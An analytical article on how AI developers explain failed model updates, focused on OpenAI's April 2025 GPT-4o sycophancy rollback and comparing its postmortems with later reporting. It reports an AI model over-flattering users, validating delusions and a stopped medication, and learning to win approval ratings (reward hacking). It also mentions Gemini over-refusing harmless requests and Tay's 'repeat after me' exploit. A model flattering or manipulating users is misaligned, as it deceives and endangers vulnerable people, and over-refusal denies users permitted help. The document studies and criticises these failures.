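# How AI companies explain failed model updates: what post-incident reports reveal and what they leave out

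## What a model update is and how companies came to explain failures

Companies keep changing their AI models after releasing them to the public. A model update is any change that alters how a deployed model answers people. Most updates pass without complaint, but some make the model worse. It may start to flatter its users, lose track of a task, or produce gibberish. A drop in quality or safety after a change is called a regression. The developer may then withdraw the change, which is called a rollback, and publish a post-incident report, also called a postmortem, that explains what went wrong, why, and what the developer will do differently.

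Outsiders depend heavily on post-incident reports because the developer holds the training records, test results and server logs, while users see only the model's answers. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, have published the most detailed reports so far. Both borrowed the format from software engineers, who developed it for website outages.

### Four places where an update can go wrong

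A model's weights are the numbers, set by training, that determine how it responds. To change them, a company has to train the model further, usually in post-training, the later stage in which a model learns how to behave from example answers and from scores on its own answers. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company released five major updates to GPT-4o during the model's first year in ChatGPT, each with new post-training. A fault in the weights can be as ordinary as an irritating habit in a new version. For example, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.7, released in April 2026, was considerably wordier than the version before it.

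The system prompt is ordinary text containing the standing instructions that the developer puts before every conversation. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the company tried to make Opus 4.7 less wordy in Claude Code, its programming tool, by adding a line to the system prompt that capped most final answers at 100 words. The quality of the code fell, and Anthropic removed the line four days later.

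The serving system, the hardware and software that run a trained model and send back its answers, can cause bad output even when the model itself is good. In August 2025, a wrong setting on some of Anthropic's servers occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions, according to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025).

The last of the four is the harness, the product software around the model, which controls what the model sees and which tools it can use. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation so that Claude can see why it made a given edit. In March 2026 Anthropic shipped a change that was meant to clear old reasoning once, after an hour's pause. A bug caused the software to keep clearing reasoning on every turn after that, and Claude became forgetful and repetitive.

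These faults look alike from outside. If Claude ignores an instruction, its weights or prompt may have changed, the servers may be miscalculating, or the harness may have deleted the instruction before the model received it. A model's output is also partly random, so the same question can get a good answer and then a bad one when nothing has changed. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison noted in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* that complaints of decline often turn out to be unfounded. He was writing about a case where the complaints were right, because a botched upgrade of Anthropic's serving software had degraded Claude Opus 4.1 for 56.5 hours.

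Users have a few partial clues to the cause of a failure. Anthropic has said that it does not alter a released model's weights without changing the version number, so users who trust the company can rule out changed weights if the version number is the same. GPT-4o, however, kept its name through all five major updates. A programmer can also call the model directly through the API, the connection that developers use to build their own products, which bypasses the harness and the product's system prompt. The Claude Code faults of spring 2026 did not affect the API. But a direct call cannot show whether a fault is in the weights or in the serving system.

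Even reading the system prompt can mislead people about why a model's behavior changed. When GPT-4o began flattering users in April 2025, an OpenAI employee wrote on X that the company had launched it with a system message that had "unintended behavior effects". Willison (2025), in *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts*, asked whether anyone had extracted the prompt from before and after the fix. Someone had, and the two versions differed. But a few days later, OpenAI published a longer account that identified training as the likely cause.

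Developers also have trouble recognizing when a model has got worse. Anthropic found the first complaints of August 2025 hard to tell from the normal variation in user feedback. In spring 2026, three changes it had made reached different groups of users on different dates, and together they looked like one broad, inconsistent decline.

### What a rollback does

A rollback returns users to the earlier version. Engineers can do it before they understand the fault, as long as they know which change to withdraw. It also discards any improvements in the update, and it doesn't correct answers that people have already received and perhaps acted on.

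How long a fix takes depends mostly on what changed. The system prompt is text, so a company can replace a bad line quickly. Restoring old weights is harder. Anthropic's models, for example, are too large for a single chip and run across tens of chips or more, and a company restoring old weights has to move all its traffic to them while people are using the service. In the GPT-4o case, OpenAI changed the system prompt late on a Sunday to soften the behaviour and began the full rollback on Monday. It took about 24 hours, which OpenAI attributed to keeping the service stable and avoiding new faults.

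Experience supported that caution. According to OpenAI's status page (OpenAI, 2024), engineers began a rollback on 17 June 2024 because of a problem in the software that runs the model. During the rollback, another part of the system faltered, and at one point most requests to ChatGPT were failing. Google's *Lessons Learned from Twenty Years of Site Reliability Engineering* recommends, as a rule of thumb, reserving riskier remedies for more severe outages.

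Sometimes a company has no sound weights to go back to, as OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* describes. GPT-5.5 had already started training when OpenAI found out why its models kept mentioning goblins, so the company added an instruction to the prompt in Codex, its programming tool. Such an instruction suppresses a habit without removing it from the weights.

Repairs to the other two layers can be slow for more ordinary reasons. In September 2025, Anthropic took two weeks to roll out one serving-system fix to every platform that offers Claude. When the harness is a program on the user's own computer, users get the fix only when they install the new version.

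### The postmortem as engineers developed it

Site reliability engineering is Google's name for the work of keeping large online services running. Google described how it writes postmortems in a 2016 book on the subject. *Postmortem Action Items* (Lunney, Lueder and Beyer, 2017) restates the book's definition of a postmortem: a written record of an incident that covers its impact, what engineers did to resolve it, its root cause or causes, and the follow-up actions that should prevent a repeat.

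The book's chapter on the practice, Google's *Postmortem Culture*, advises teams to decide in advance which events call for a postmortem. The usual triggers include a loss of service or quality that users can see, any loss of data, a rollback by the engineer on duty, and a monitoring failure, which generally means that a person had to discover the problem. A model update that a company withdraws after public complaints would meet several of these criteria.

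Google's *Example Postmortem* shows the form with an invented incident, in which a search service for Shakespeare's works goes down for 66 minutes after the discovery of a new sonnet. Its parts are these:

- Impact: an estimated 1.21 billion lost queries and no lost revenue.
- Trigger and root cause, which the form keeps apart. The trigger was a sudden rush of traffic. The root cause was an older flaw: each search for a word that Shakespeare had never used tied up a little of the system's resources and did not release it. The new sonnet contained such a word, and everybody searched for it.
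- Detection: monitoring software noticed the errors and alerted the engineer on duty.
- Timeline: an entry every few minutes, including a mistaken calculation that cost the team time.
- Action items: nine of them, each with a named owner and a type, such as "prevent" or "mitigate".
- Lessons: what went well, what went wrong, and where the team was lucky.

The best-known rule is that a postmortem must be blameless. It describes what in the system allowed the failure, on the assumption that everyone involved meant well and acted sensibly on the information they had. Google traces the idea to healthcare and avionics, where mistakes can kill. The rule exists because people who expect punishment hide what they know, and then nobody can fix the underlying weakness. In one example from Google, an engineer's release took down a critical service for four minutes. He rolled it back at once and received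 a round of applause at a company-wide meeting.

Google's *Postmortem Culture*, a companion chapter with the same title in a later workbook, compares a deliberately bad postmortem with a good one. Both describe a real incident in which an automated process erased the disks of a whole class of Google's servers around the world within minutes. The bad version gives no figure except the duration, blames one engineer, and proposes to "make humans less error-prone". It appeared four months late, after the fault had recurred. The good version came out within a week and had action items that somebody could check, such as an alert that fires when more than a set share of machines disappears.

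Google wrote this guidance for documents that stay mostly inside the company, though it suggests sharing them "perhaps even with your customers". Senior engineers with access to the data review each draft and check whether the root cause goes deep enough and whether the impact assessment is complete. Readers outside the company don't have that access. The blameless rule also works differently in public. Colleagues generally know who made a decision and under what pressure, so they lose little information when the name is left out. For the public, leaving it out can hide whether a failure began with a coding mistake or a management decision. Customers may also want to test the rule's assumption that everyone had good intentions.

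### When the fault is in behaviour

An outage is comparatively easy to write up because software counts the failed requests. OpenAI's *Elevated errors for ChatGPT* (2025) is typical in giving an exact start, end and cause: many users got blank responses from 9:48 to 11:19 a.m. on 19 February 2025 because a misconfigured internal experiment had flooded the system with traffic.

A model that flatters people or writes worse code still returns an answer every time, so error counts stay flat and the company learns of the problem mainly from its users. It then has to work out when the problem began and how large it was. A company can count the requests that reached a faulty server, but somebody would have to read and judge the answers to count how many were worse, and Anthropic says its privacy rules limit when engineers may look at users' conversations. People can also disagree about whether there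 is a fault. For example, the users who tried the flattering GPT-4o before its release seemed to like it.

The search for a root cause also changes. In the Shakespeare example, one engineer finds the flaw in the logs and confirms it in the code. OpenAI's early assessment of GPT-4o was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, may together have made the model flatter users. Reliability engineers have seen this pattern in outages, and *Site Reliability Engineering, 2nd Edition* (Beyer, Jones and colleagues, 2026) has a chapter on safety engineering that starts from major outages in which no single component fails. Such an outage clearly ends when the service works again, but to tell whether a model's manner of speaking has been fixed, the company must first decide what counts as normal.

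### Three early explanations

Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that talked with people on Twitter, in March 2016, and users soon got it to post racist and sexist remarks. Peter Lee, a corporate vice president at Microsoft, wrote on its blog that the company had prepared for many types of abuse but had made "a critical oversight for this specific attack". Lee took full responsibility but did not describe the attack. Press reports did describe it. According to The Johns Hopkins News-Letter's *Microsoft creates human-like chatbot* (2016), anyone could make Tay repeat a message by tweeting "repeat after me" before it. Microsoft may have had a fair reason to leave this out, since a published attack is easy to copy, but readers of the post could not judge how foreseeable the weakness had been.

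OpenAI's *Unexpected responses from ChatGPT* (2024) explains more of the mechanism. ChatGPT began giving nonsensical answers on February 20, 2024. The notice contains a short timeline, with the problem identified seven minutes after the first entry, and an explanation that followed about a day later. A change meant to improve the user experience had introduced a bug at the step where the model picks the numbers that stand for words. The underlying fault was in the inference kernels, the small programs that do the model's arithmetic on graphics chips. They gave wrong results on certain configurations, which puts the failure in the serving system. The notice doesn't include the number of users affected, the reason testing missed the bug, or any follow-up action beyond the fix. In a forum thread, *Can someone explain to me what went wrong with ChatGPT*, one person quoted the notice and asked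 what it meant.

Three days after the ChatGPT fault, Google explained why its Gemini app had produced inaccurate and offensive pictures of people. Senior vice president Prabhakar Raghavan (2024) gave two causes in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people but had failed to allow for requests where a range was plainly wrong, such as historical scenes. The model had also become far more cautious than intended and refused harmless requests. Raghavan did not explain how it became too cautious, or whether the tuning was in the model's weights or in instructions that the app added. The feature was only three weeks old, so Google switched off pictures of people altogether. Raghavan promised to "improve it significantly" and test it extensively before its return. Google's workbook lists "improve" among the words to avoid in an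 action item because nobody can tell when the work is done.

### The forms an explanation takes

Companies now explain faults in several ways, which differ a good deal in depth:

- A notice on a status page, the public page that shows whether a service is working. Anthropic's *Some users are experiencing memory leaks in Claude Code 2.1.27* (2026) consists of three entries over 48 minutes, the last of which tells users to install a newer version.
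- An entry in a changelog or release notes, the running list of changes to a product. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic had announced two of its Claude Code changes this way. Such an entry usually predates any sign of harm. OpenAI has conceded that its release notes for GPT-4o contained too little information.
- A post or thread on X, often from an individual employee. It is quick, and the diagnosis may not last. Anthropic set up an account there in 2026 to explain product decisions, and said it would post the same updates on GitHub, a site where programmers share code.
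- A question session. OpenAI's head of model behaviour, Joanne Jang, took questions on Reddit within hours of the GPT-4o rollback, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong*.
- A company blog post, such as Raghavan's or Lee's.
- A long technical report. Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, had found OpenAI's first post on GPT-4o "relatively thin" and compared its second to a good outage postmortem, except that the incident was a personality bug.

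One incident can pass through several of these. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025) began on 9 September as a status notice about two bugs the company had already fixed. On 12 September Anthropic added that it had found the root causes and would publish a postmortem. The technical report followed on 17 September and described three bugs, with excerpts of code. Anthropic wrote that it does not typically share this level of detail about its infrastructure, but did so because of the scope and complexity of the faults.

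## The GPT-4o rollback of April 2025 and what emerged later

In spring 2025, GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI updated it at the end of April, and it began to flatter people so heavily that the company withdrew the update within days. Researchers call this sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter or agree with users even when doing so makes its answers less accurate or harms the users' interests. OpenAI explained the failure twice in one week. Seven months later, The New York Times published an investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, so outsiders can compare an unusual amount of inside testimony with the company's own report.

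### The timeline

Most of the dates come from the second of the two explanations that OpenAI published:

- Thursday 24 April: OpenAI starts sending the update to users.
- Friday 25 April: the rollout is complete.
- Sunday 27 April: after two days of watching usage and feedback, the company concludes that the model is not behaving as it should. Late that night it changes the system prompt to reduce the flattery.
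- Monday 28 April: the full rollback begins.
- Tuesday 29 April: OpenAI publishes a short post.
- Friday 2 May: OpenAI publishes a long one.

Users had meanwhile filled social media with examples. In one, recounted in Willison's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the model called a proposal to sell excrement on a stick "absolutely brilliant". Some were more worrying. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) cites a user who claimed to have stopped taking medication and to hear radio signals through the walls. ChatGPT answered that it was proud of the user for "speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully". The Fortune reporter Sharon Goldman noticed the change in ordinary work. In *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up* (2025), she wrote that the model called her outline ideas "absolutely pivotal" and praised her instincts, and that she enjoyed it until she wondered whether it would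 ever tell her that an idea was second-rate.

People shared these answers because they were funny or alarming, so they can't show how often the model behaved this way. But OpenAI acknowledged in its long post that, as well as flattering users, the model had validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

### Two posts, three days apart

In the first post, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (2025), the company gave a single cause. It had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully allowed for the way people's dealings with ChatGPT change over time. Willison, who called this post thin, thought it more notable that OpenAI had put an article about a chatbot's personality on its news site at all. The second post covers much more:

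| | Short post, 29 April | Long post, 2 May |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Too much weight on short-term feedback | Several changes that together weakened the main reward signal |
| Timing | "Last week's" update | Dates for rollout, prompt change and rollback |
| Scale | ChatGPT has 500 million weekly users | No figure |
| Tests before release | Not described | Each type of review, and what most of them showed |
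| Decision to launch | Not mentioned | "The wrong call" |
| Changes to training | Revise the use of feedback; steer training away from sycophancy | None listed |
| Changes to review | More user testing and more evaluations | Behaviour problems can block a launch; new tests for sycophancy |

Willison likened the long post to a good outage postmortem. He thought the biggest mistake it revealed was that OpenAI had let automated tests and user trials overrule its own experts. Nathan Lambert, a post-training researcher, predicted in *Sycophancy and the art of the model* (2025) that people would cite the post as one of the best summaries of how a leading developer decides to release a model. He also said that the review process OpenAI described was standard practice.

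In its two posts, OpenAI described its use of ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons differently. In the long post, it wrote that the April update introduced an additional reward signal based on these ratings. Willison was surprised that the company had apparently never used the data that way before, since it had been collecting it for a couple of years. In the short post, however, OpenAI mentioned the buttons as a normal part of how it teaches its models to behave. Both statements can be true if the company had previously used the ratings in another way, such as choosing training examples, but it did not explain the difference.

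The promised fixes changed as well. In the long post, OpenAI commits to treating faults such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even when it can't measure them precisely and user trials look good. It also promises to give hands-on testing more weight, let volunteers try some updates early, and announce even subtle changes along with their known limitations. These promises all concern testing, approval and communication. In the short post, OpenAI had at least promised to change how it uses feedback and to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction", although it did not say how it would measure that.

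In *GPT-4o sycophancy post mortem* (2025), Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, thanked OpenAI for the detail but pointed out that the company had not promised to stop using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward. If those ratings helped cause the problem, better tests would catch the next flattering model before release, but training would keep pushing models toward flattery.

### How a new reward signal can produce flattery

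OpenAI described its post-training in some detail. It starts with a base model already trained on a large body of text, and trains it to imitate good answers written by people or by existing models. Then comes reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to a prompt, reward signals rate them, and the training software adjusts the model's weights to make highly rated kinds of answer more likely. The signals cover, among other things, whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether users like it, and whether it follows the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave. According to OpenAI, the choice of signals and their relative weighting shape the model's final behaviour.

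OpenAI's "early assessment" was that the changes in the April update had together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It added that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and so had probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose training uses a weighted sum of two scores, one from the primary signal and one from user feedback, with weights that always sum to 1. A candid reply scores well on the primary signal, and a flattering reply scores well on user feedback.

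| Invented example | Primary signal | User feedback | Total with feedback weighted 0.2 | Total with feedback weighted 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid reply | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.72 | 0.64 |
| Flattering reply | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.72 |

With feedback weighted at 0.2, the candid reply scores 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.72 and beats the flattering one, so training makes candor more likely. At 0.4, the flattering reply scores higher. The scores from the primary signal are unchanged and still favor the candid reply, but they count for less in the total.

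The candid reply loses once the feedback weight rises above about 0.29. Suppose engineers try three changes, each of which raises the weight by 0.05. Any one of them takes it from 0.2 to 0.25, where the candid reply still wins, but all three together take it to 0.35, where it loses. OpenAI said that it often tests small adjustments independently before combining them into one model, and that each change in the April update had looked beneficial alone. Unlike this example, the real update also involved changes to memory and fresher data. OpenAI did not publish the weights or say what the primary signal measures, so outsiders cannot work out how far the balance moved.

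Developers usually train a separate model, called a reward model, to predict which of two answers a person would prefer, but a thumbs-up rates only one. Lambert inferred that OpenAI had trained a reward model to predict these single ratings, which is unusual but possible, and that the new reward was too easy to satisfy. In his experience, when training combines several rewards, a model improves fastest on the simplest one. He also quoted John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, who suspected that sycophancy arises when the same person writes the prompt and judges the answer, as ChatGPT users do when they click thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

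The risk of training models on user approval was already known. Georgetown Law's brief cites a 2023 study by Anthropic in which models trained to predict human preferences often favoured well-written flattery over accurate answers that contradicted the user. The study used 266 common misconceptions, such as the belief that only volcanic activity forms mountains. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher whom Mowshowitz quotes, said that including thumbs-up data at all was risky. Emmett Shear, who was briefly OpenAI's interim chief executive in 2023, argued that a model rewarded for solving maths problems might find a way to cheat, but a model rewarded for pleasing users will learn to manipulate them.

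OpenAI's long post did not discuss the system message as a possible cause, although an OpenAI employee had blamed it in a post on X. A hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the old and new prompts. According to Goldman, the old version included the instruction to "try to match the user's vibe", and the new one included the instruction to "avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". OpenAI did not confirm either text. The long post mentioned the prompt only as a quick remedy, so readers can't tell how much of the flattery came from training and how much from an instruction to imitate the user's mood.

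### What the tests showed before launch

OpenAI reviews an update in several ways before everyone gets it, and in its long post it went through them in turn.

OpenAI's offline evaluations, which test a model on fixed questions without real users, covered maths, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness. The results "generally looked good". None of the tests OpenAI used to approve updates measured sycophancy. The company was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, but had not made that work part of its release process.

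A test for sycophancy would not have been hard to design. The Model Spec already instructed models not to be sycophantic and, on factual questions, not to change the facts in an answer to suit the user's phrasing. A tester can therefore ask the same question twice, once neutrally and once with the user's mistaken opinion attached, and compare the answers. Anthropic had developed a sycophancy evaluation in 2022 and published its test questions. In the Reddit question session after the rollback, OpenAI's Joanne Jang said that the company was looking for a more "objective" and scalable way to evaluate sycophancy, according to Axios' *AI sycophancy* (2025). Flattery in general is harder to evaluate this way than answers to factual questions, because people disagree about how much praise is too much.

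In the second kind of review, which OpenAI calls "vibe checks", its own experts talk to the model. Some of them said that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI said that nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy in this testing, and that some testers were more concerned about the model's tone and style. These concerns overlap, since excessive praise is partly a matter of tone.

Safety evaluations could block a launch, but they focused mostly on malicious users. OpenAI also tested answers on high-stakes topics, including suicide and health. It had some tests for deception and hallucination, where a model makes things up, but used them mainly to track progress. The company did not report how the April update had scored on any of these. Readers therefore can't tell whether a model that praised people for stopping their medication had passed the health tests, or whether those tests included no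 similar cases.

In the last stage, an A/B test, OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their behaviour with that of other users. Those who got the new version seemed to like it, but OpenAI didn't say how many there were, how long the trial lasted or how strong their preference was. The test was also partly circular, which the post doesn't discuss. It counted thumbs-up ratings, among other things, and OpenAI had just trained the model on those ratings. A model that had learned to win approval would do well on such a test whether or not its answers were better.

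OpenAI's measurements looked good, but some expert testers were uneasy. The company launched the update "due to the positive signals from the users who tried out the model" and later wrote that it should have paid closer attention to the testers. Lambert had some sympathy. By his estimate, a developer checks hundreds of signals before a release, and researchers have learned to trust measurements over gut feeling. Mowshowitz had much less sympathy. He was stunned that warnings from expert testers had not stopped the launch, and he wanted those testers to have a veto. He also thought adding a test for sycophancy was too narrow a response, because OpenAI would still miss any fault it had not thought to test for.

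### What The New York Times added

The most important later source is *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025). Some of the employees the reporters interviewed spoke with the company's approval, and others asked for anonymity because they feared losing their jobs. Readers can't check what the anonymous staff said, but the reporters say how many people supported each of several main claims.

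Much of what they found adds detail to OpenAI's account without contradicting it. Engineers had built many candidate versions of the April update, each trained slightly differently. They tested the handful that scored best for intelligence and safety on users. Users preferred the answers from one version, known inside the company as HH, and, according to four employees, those who tried it were more likely to come back to ChatGPT every day.

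OpenAI wrote that rewards during training favoured agreeable answers. According to the Times, the company then also picked the candidate version that users liked best. That choice would tend to select the most flattering version, even if all the candidates had been trained in the same way.

By April 2025, the rate at which people returned to ChatGPT each day or week had become an important measure at OpenAI. Nick Turley, who became head of ChatGPT in 2025 and oversaw the update, told the reporters that OpenAI had hired an audience measurement company in early 2023 to track how often people used the product. Some colleagues objected at the time. OpenAI's long post refers only to "usage patterns", in a list of things that A/B tests measure. Hannah Wong, an OpenAI spokeswoman, replied that the company pays attention to whether users return because it shows that they find ChatGPT useful.

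Lambert had heard something different in May 2025 from people who train model behaviour at the leading laboratories. They told him that user retention "isn't remotely on their radar", and he saw the failure as an honest error in training and testing. Both accounts may be accurate, since the staff who shape a model's behaviour can ignore retention while the product managers who choose between finished versions watch it closely.

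In the fall of 2024, OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed another 981 people who used it daily for a month. The researchers published the results in March 2025, a month before the update. On average, the people who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes. Lonely or distressed people may use it more, so this doesn't show that ChatGPT harmed them, but it does mean that a rise in daily use was not clear evidence of a better product. One idea from the study was to suggest a break to people in very long sessions. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the researchers weren't sure how hard to press the product team, that some colleagues thought the study was too small, and that the idea lapsed for months.

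Executives had also received warnings from outside the company. In March 2025, Sam Altman, the chief executive, and other leaders got a stream of emails from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as nobody else had and was revealing mysteries of the universe. Altman asked colleagues to look into it. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, said that the emails had alerted the company to this new behaviour. OpenAI's long post listed among its biggest lessons that many people now turned to ChatGPT for advice on intimate matters, which it said had been less common a year earlier. The post doesn't mention the emails or the study. Gretchen Krueger, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, told the Times that some of the harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". In 2020, her tests of an earlier model had sometimes produced disturbing advice on eating disorders and suicidal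 thoughts.

The investigation also suggests why OpenAI gave no estimate of the harm. Its misuse team was searching conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but the company was not yet searching for signs of self-harm or distress. After August 2025 it analysed a sample of conversations and found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users, equivalent to about 560,000 people. That figure describes users of a later model and can't be applied to the week of the update, but it does show that OpenAI could produce such an estimate once it searched for these signs.

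### Where the accounts conflict

OpenAI's account and the article conflict most sharply over the warning from the expert testers. OpenAI wrote that "sycophancy wasn't explicitly flagged" in its hands-on testing and that some testers felt the model was slightly off. A member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team had found HH too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users with over-the-top language. According to three employees, the team set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. The article places this discussion before the launch.

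OpenAI's sentence may be narrowly true. In the same passage, the company acknowledged that staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while", and messages in a chat channel are not formal test results. But most readers of the post would conclude that the testers had a vague feeling they couldn't name. If the employees are right, the testers had correctly identified the fault, the main failure was the decision to overrule them, and the missing test matters less than OpenAI's account suggests.

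OpenAI's original wording is easy to misread. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* (2025), an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reported that testers had been told to focus on tone and style, but OpenAI had said only that some testers were more concerned about tone and style.

The accounts also differ about which version OpenAI restored. OpenAI said in both posts that users were back on an earlier version with more balanced behaviour or responses, but it named the version in neither. According to the Times, it was GG, a late-March update that was also sycophantic. OpenAI had kept GG to avoid losing its gains in maths, science and coding. The DeepLearning.AI article names a different version, from November 2024. Altman blamed more than one recent update when he described the chatbot on X as "too sycophant-y and annoying", and the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge had reported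 on ChatGPT's flattery before the April complaints began. The Times account is more convincing because it draws on interviews with staff and fits Altman's remark, but OpenAI could have settled the question by naming the version.

OpenAI's description of the restored version, GG, as "more balanced" was accurate if GG flattered people less than the withdrawn update, HH. But it was still likely to make readers think the problem was over. Altman's remark on X was more candid than either of the company's formal reports.

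If GG was already sycophantic, OpenAI's causal account also needs some revision. The company said that its primary reward signal had been holding sycophancy in check until the April changes weakened it, but the signal can't have been working very well if the March update had the same fault. A reward signal that first appeared in April also can't explain flattery in March. The flattery may have had another source. The Wall Street Journal, as summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much* (2026), found that OpenAI had shown users millions of pairs of slightly different answers and used their choices to train updates to GPT-4o. These comparisons could favour flattery for the same reason as a thumbs-up. It is unclear from the summary which updates used them, so the link to GG is only a possibility.

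The Times reporters describe the cause more firmly than OpenAI did. In their account, staff met in a "war room" on the Monday, examined what had gone into HH and found that training had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. OpenAI gave a similar explanation, but it called its assessment early and said that several changes may each have contributed. It has not published an experiment in which it retrained the model without the new signal, which would be the most direct way to test the explanation.

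Two smaller differences remain. In the long post, OpenAI said that it had not proactively announced the update because it expected the change to be subtle. But Altman had announced it on X that Friday and said that it improved "both intelligence and personality". His message didn't describe what had changed, so OpenAI was still right to admit that it had communicated badly. The reporters also place the vibe check after the A/B test, whereas OpenAI listed it earlier. If the reporters have the order right, the tone team was objecting to a version that users had already preferred, which would have made its objection harder to press.

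### Was the restored model fixed?

Steven Adler, who had led OpenAI's testing for dangerous capabilities, raised this question six days after the long post. In *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* (2025), he argued that OpenAI should certainly have had tests for sycophancy, but that their absence was only part of the problem. He also asked what such tests would have shown. If they would have missed the sycophancy, adding them would not prevent the next failure. He worried that preventing misbehaviour might be much harder than people assumed.

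He had given Goldman one reason a week earlier. Training a model not to be sycophantic, he said, may instead teach it to avoid sycophancy only "when it'll be obvious". Such a model could stop calling silly business ideas brilliant and pass a simple test, but still agree too readily with a user's view of an illness or a quarrel. Sanmi Koyejo, who studies trustworthy AI at Stanford, also told Goldman that research pointed to the need for deeper changes in how companies develop and train models, rather than a quick fix.

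VentureBeat reported at the time of the rollback that a developer, Tim Duffy, had created a benchmark called syco-bench to compare sycophancy across models. Outsiders could use such tests to check whether a model still flattered people, but not to determine which of its promised changes OpenAI had made or whether those changes caused any improvement.

According to the Times investigation, ChatGPT continued to confirm some people's delusions through the spring and summer of 2025. The reporters found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with it. Nine went to hospital and three died. These cases do not measure the effect of the April update, which was in full use for only a few days, and some of the conversations began before it. Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in April, had started talking to ChatGPT about suicide in March.

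In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o as the default with GPT-5, which validated users less and pushed back against delusional thinking. Stanford psychiatrists who compared the two models found that GPT-5 was better at detecting mental health problems but still missed harmful patterns that built up over a long conversation. Some users complained that GPT-5 was cold. In October, according to four employees, Turley told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users and declared a "Code Orange". A linked memo set a goal of increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year, so OpenAI was again trying to raise a usage measure close to the one that had favoured HH.

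### OpenAI's public commitments

Four former US government technologists wrote the Georgetown brief, which appeared in July 2025, before the Times investigation. They compared OpenAI's two posts with its earlier public promises. OpenAI had instructed its models in the Model Spec not to be sycophantic, but it had no release test for sycophancy. It had promised "rigorous measurement" and "proactive risk mitigation" in its safety commitments, but it launched the update after some of its experts had raised concerns. Ten days before the launch, OpenAI had written in its revised policy on severe risks from AI that "we build for safety at every step". The technologists add that this revision removed mass manipulation from the risks that OpenAI assesses before release.

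The first comparison is the strongest because both halves come from OpenAI. Adler made the same point to Goldman before the rollback, saying it was concerning that OpenAI had deployed a model whose goals differed so clearly from those it had set. The argument about the safety commitments is a little weaker because phrases such as "rigorous measurement" are too general to determine exactly what would break those commitments.

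Georgetown Law also lists signs that OpenAI had been putting less into safety. The company had disbanded a safety team in 2024, and the Financial Times had reported in April 2025 that OpenAI was spending less time and money on safety testing. These facts are relevant, but the brief doesn't connect them to the GPT-4o decision. OpenAI's review did produce a warning, and more testing time would not have helped much if managers were going to trust the user trials anyway.

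The brief ends with questions that the posts had not answered: who had authorised the release, what score an update needed to pass, how the April version compared with earlier ones, and whether OpenAI had told the people who received the flawed answers. The Times later partly answered the first by reporting that Turley oversaw the update, though it doesn't say who made the final decision. OpenAI had written that the model's behaviour could raise concerns about mental health and risky decisions, but neither post describes any direct message to users who had asked for advice during those days.

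According to the paper, nobody outside OpenAI could know whether the company had made the corrections it promised. When the paper was written, OpenAI had not published technical details of its fixes or arranged for anyone independent to verify them.

John Pressman, an AI commentator whom Mowshowitz quotes, thought the long post gave outsiders too little detail to tell a minor deployment mistake from a serious failure of the whole process. Mowshowitz partly disagreed. He thought OpenAI had said enough about the launch decision to condemn it, but much less about how the model had become sycophantic. The Times investigation later added a good deal about the decision but less about the training. The weights and the experiments behind OpenAI's diagnosis are still unpublished.

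### Lawsuits and retirement

Court cases could reveal more, because a judge can order a company to hand over internal documents. Raine's parents sued OpenAI in August 2025, and the company then acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations. In November, two legal groups filed seven more suits in California on behalf of six adults and a teenager, four of whom had died by suicide. *Let's remember who did what* (誰が何をしたか覚えていよう), a Japanese catalogue of corporate incidents that cites the Associated Press, reports their central claim that OpenAI released GPT-4o too early despite internal warnings that it was excessively sycophantic and psychologically manipulative. OpenAI called the cases heartbreaking and said it was reviewing the filings.

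This claim resembles the Times's account of the tone team, but it appears to concern the original release of GPT-4o in May 2024, not the update of April 2025. The summary also quotes no internal document, and an allegation about warnings is weaker evidence than the warnings themselves. The interviews with employees are more informative about the April decision. Early in 2026 a California judge decided to consolidate 13 suits against OpenAI, according to The Decoder. In October 2026 eight US states brought a separate case, accusing the company of harming children and deceiving their parents.

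OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026 and gave declining traffic as the reason. The Wall Street Journal reported that company officials said in internal meetings that they were also retiring it because they had found it difficult to contain the model's potential for harm and preferred to move people to safer models.

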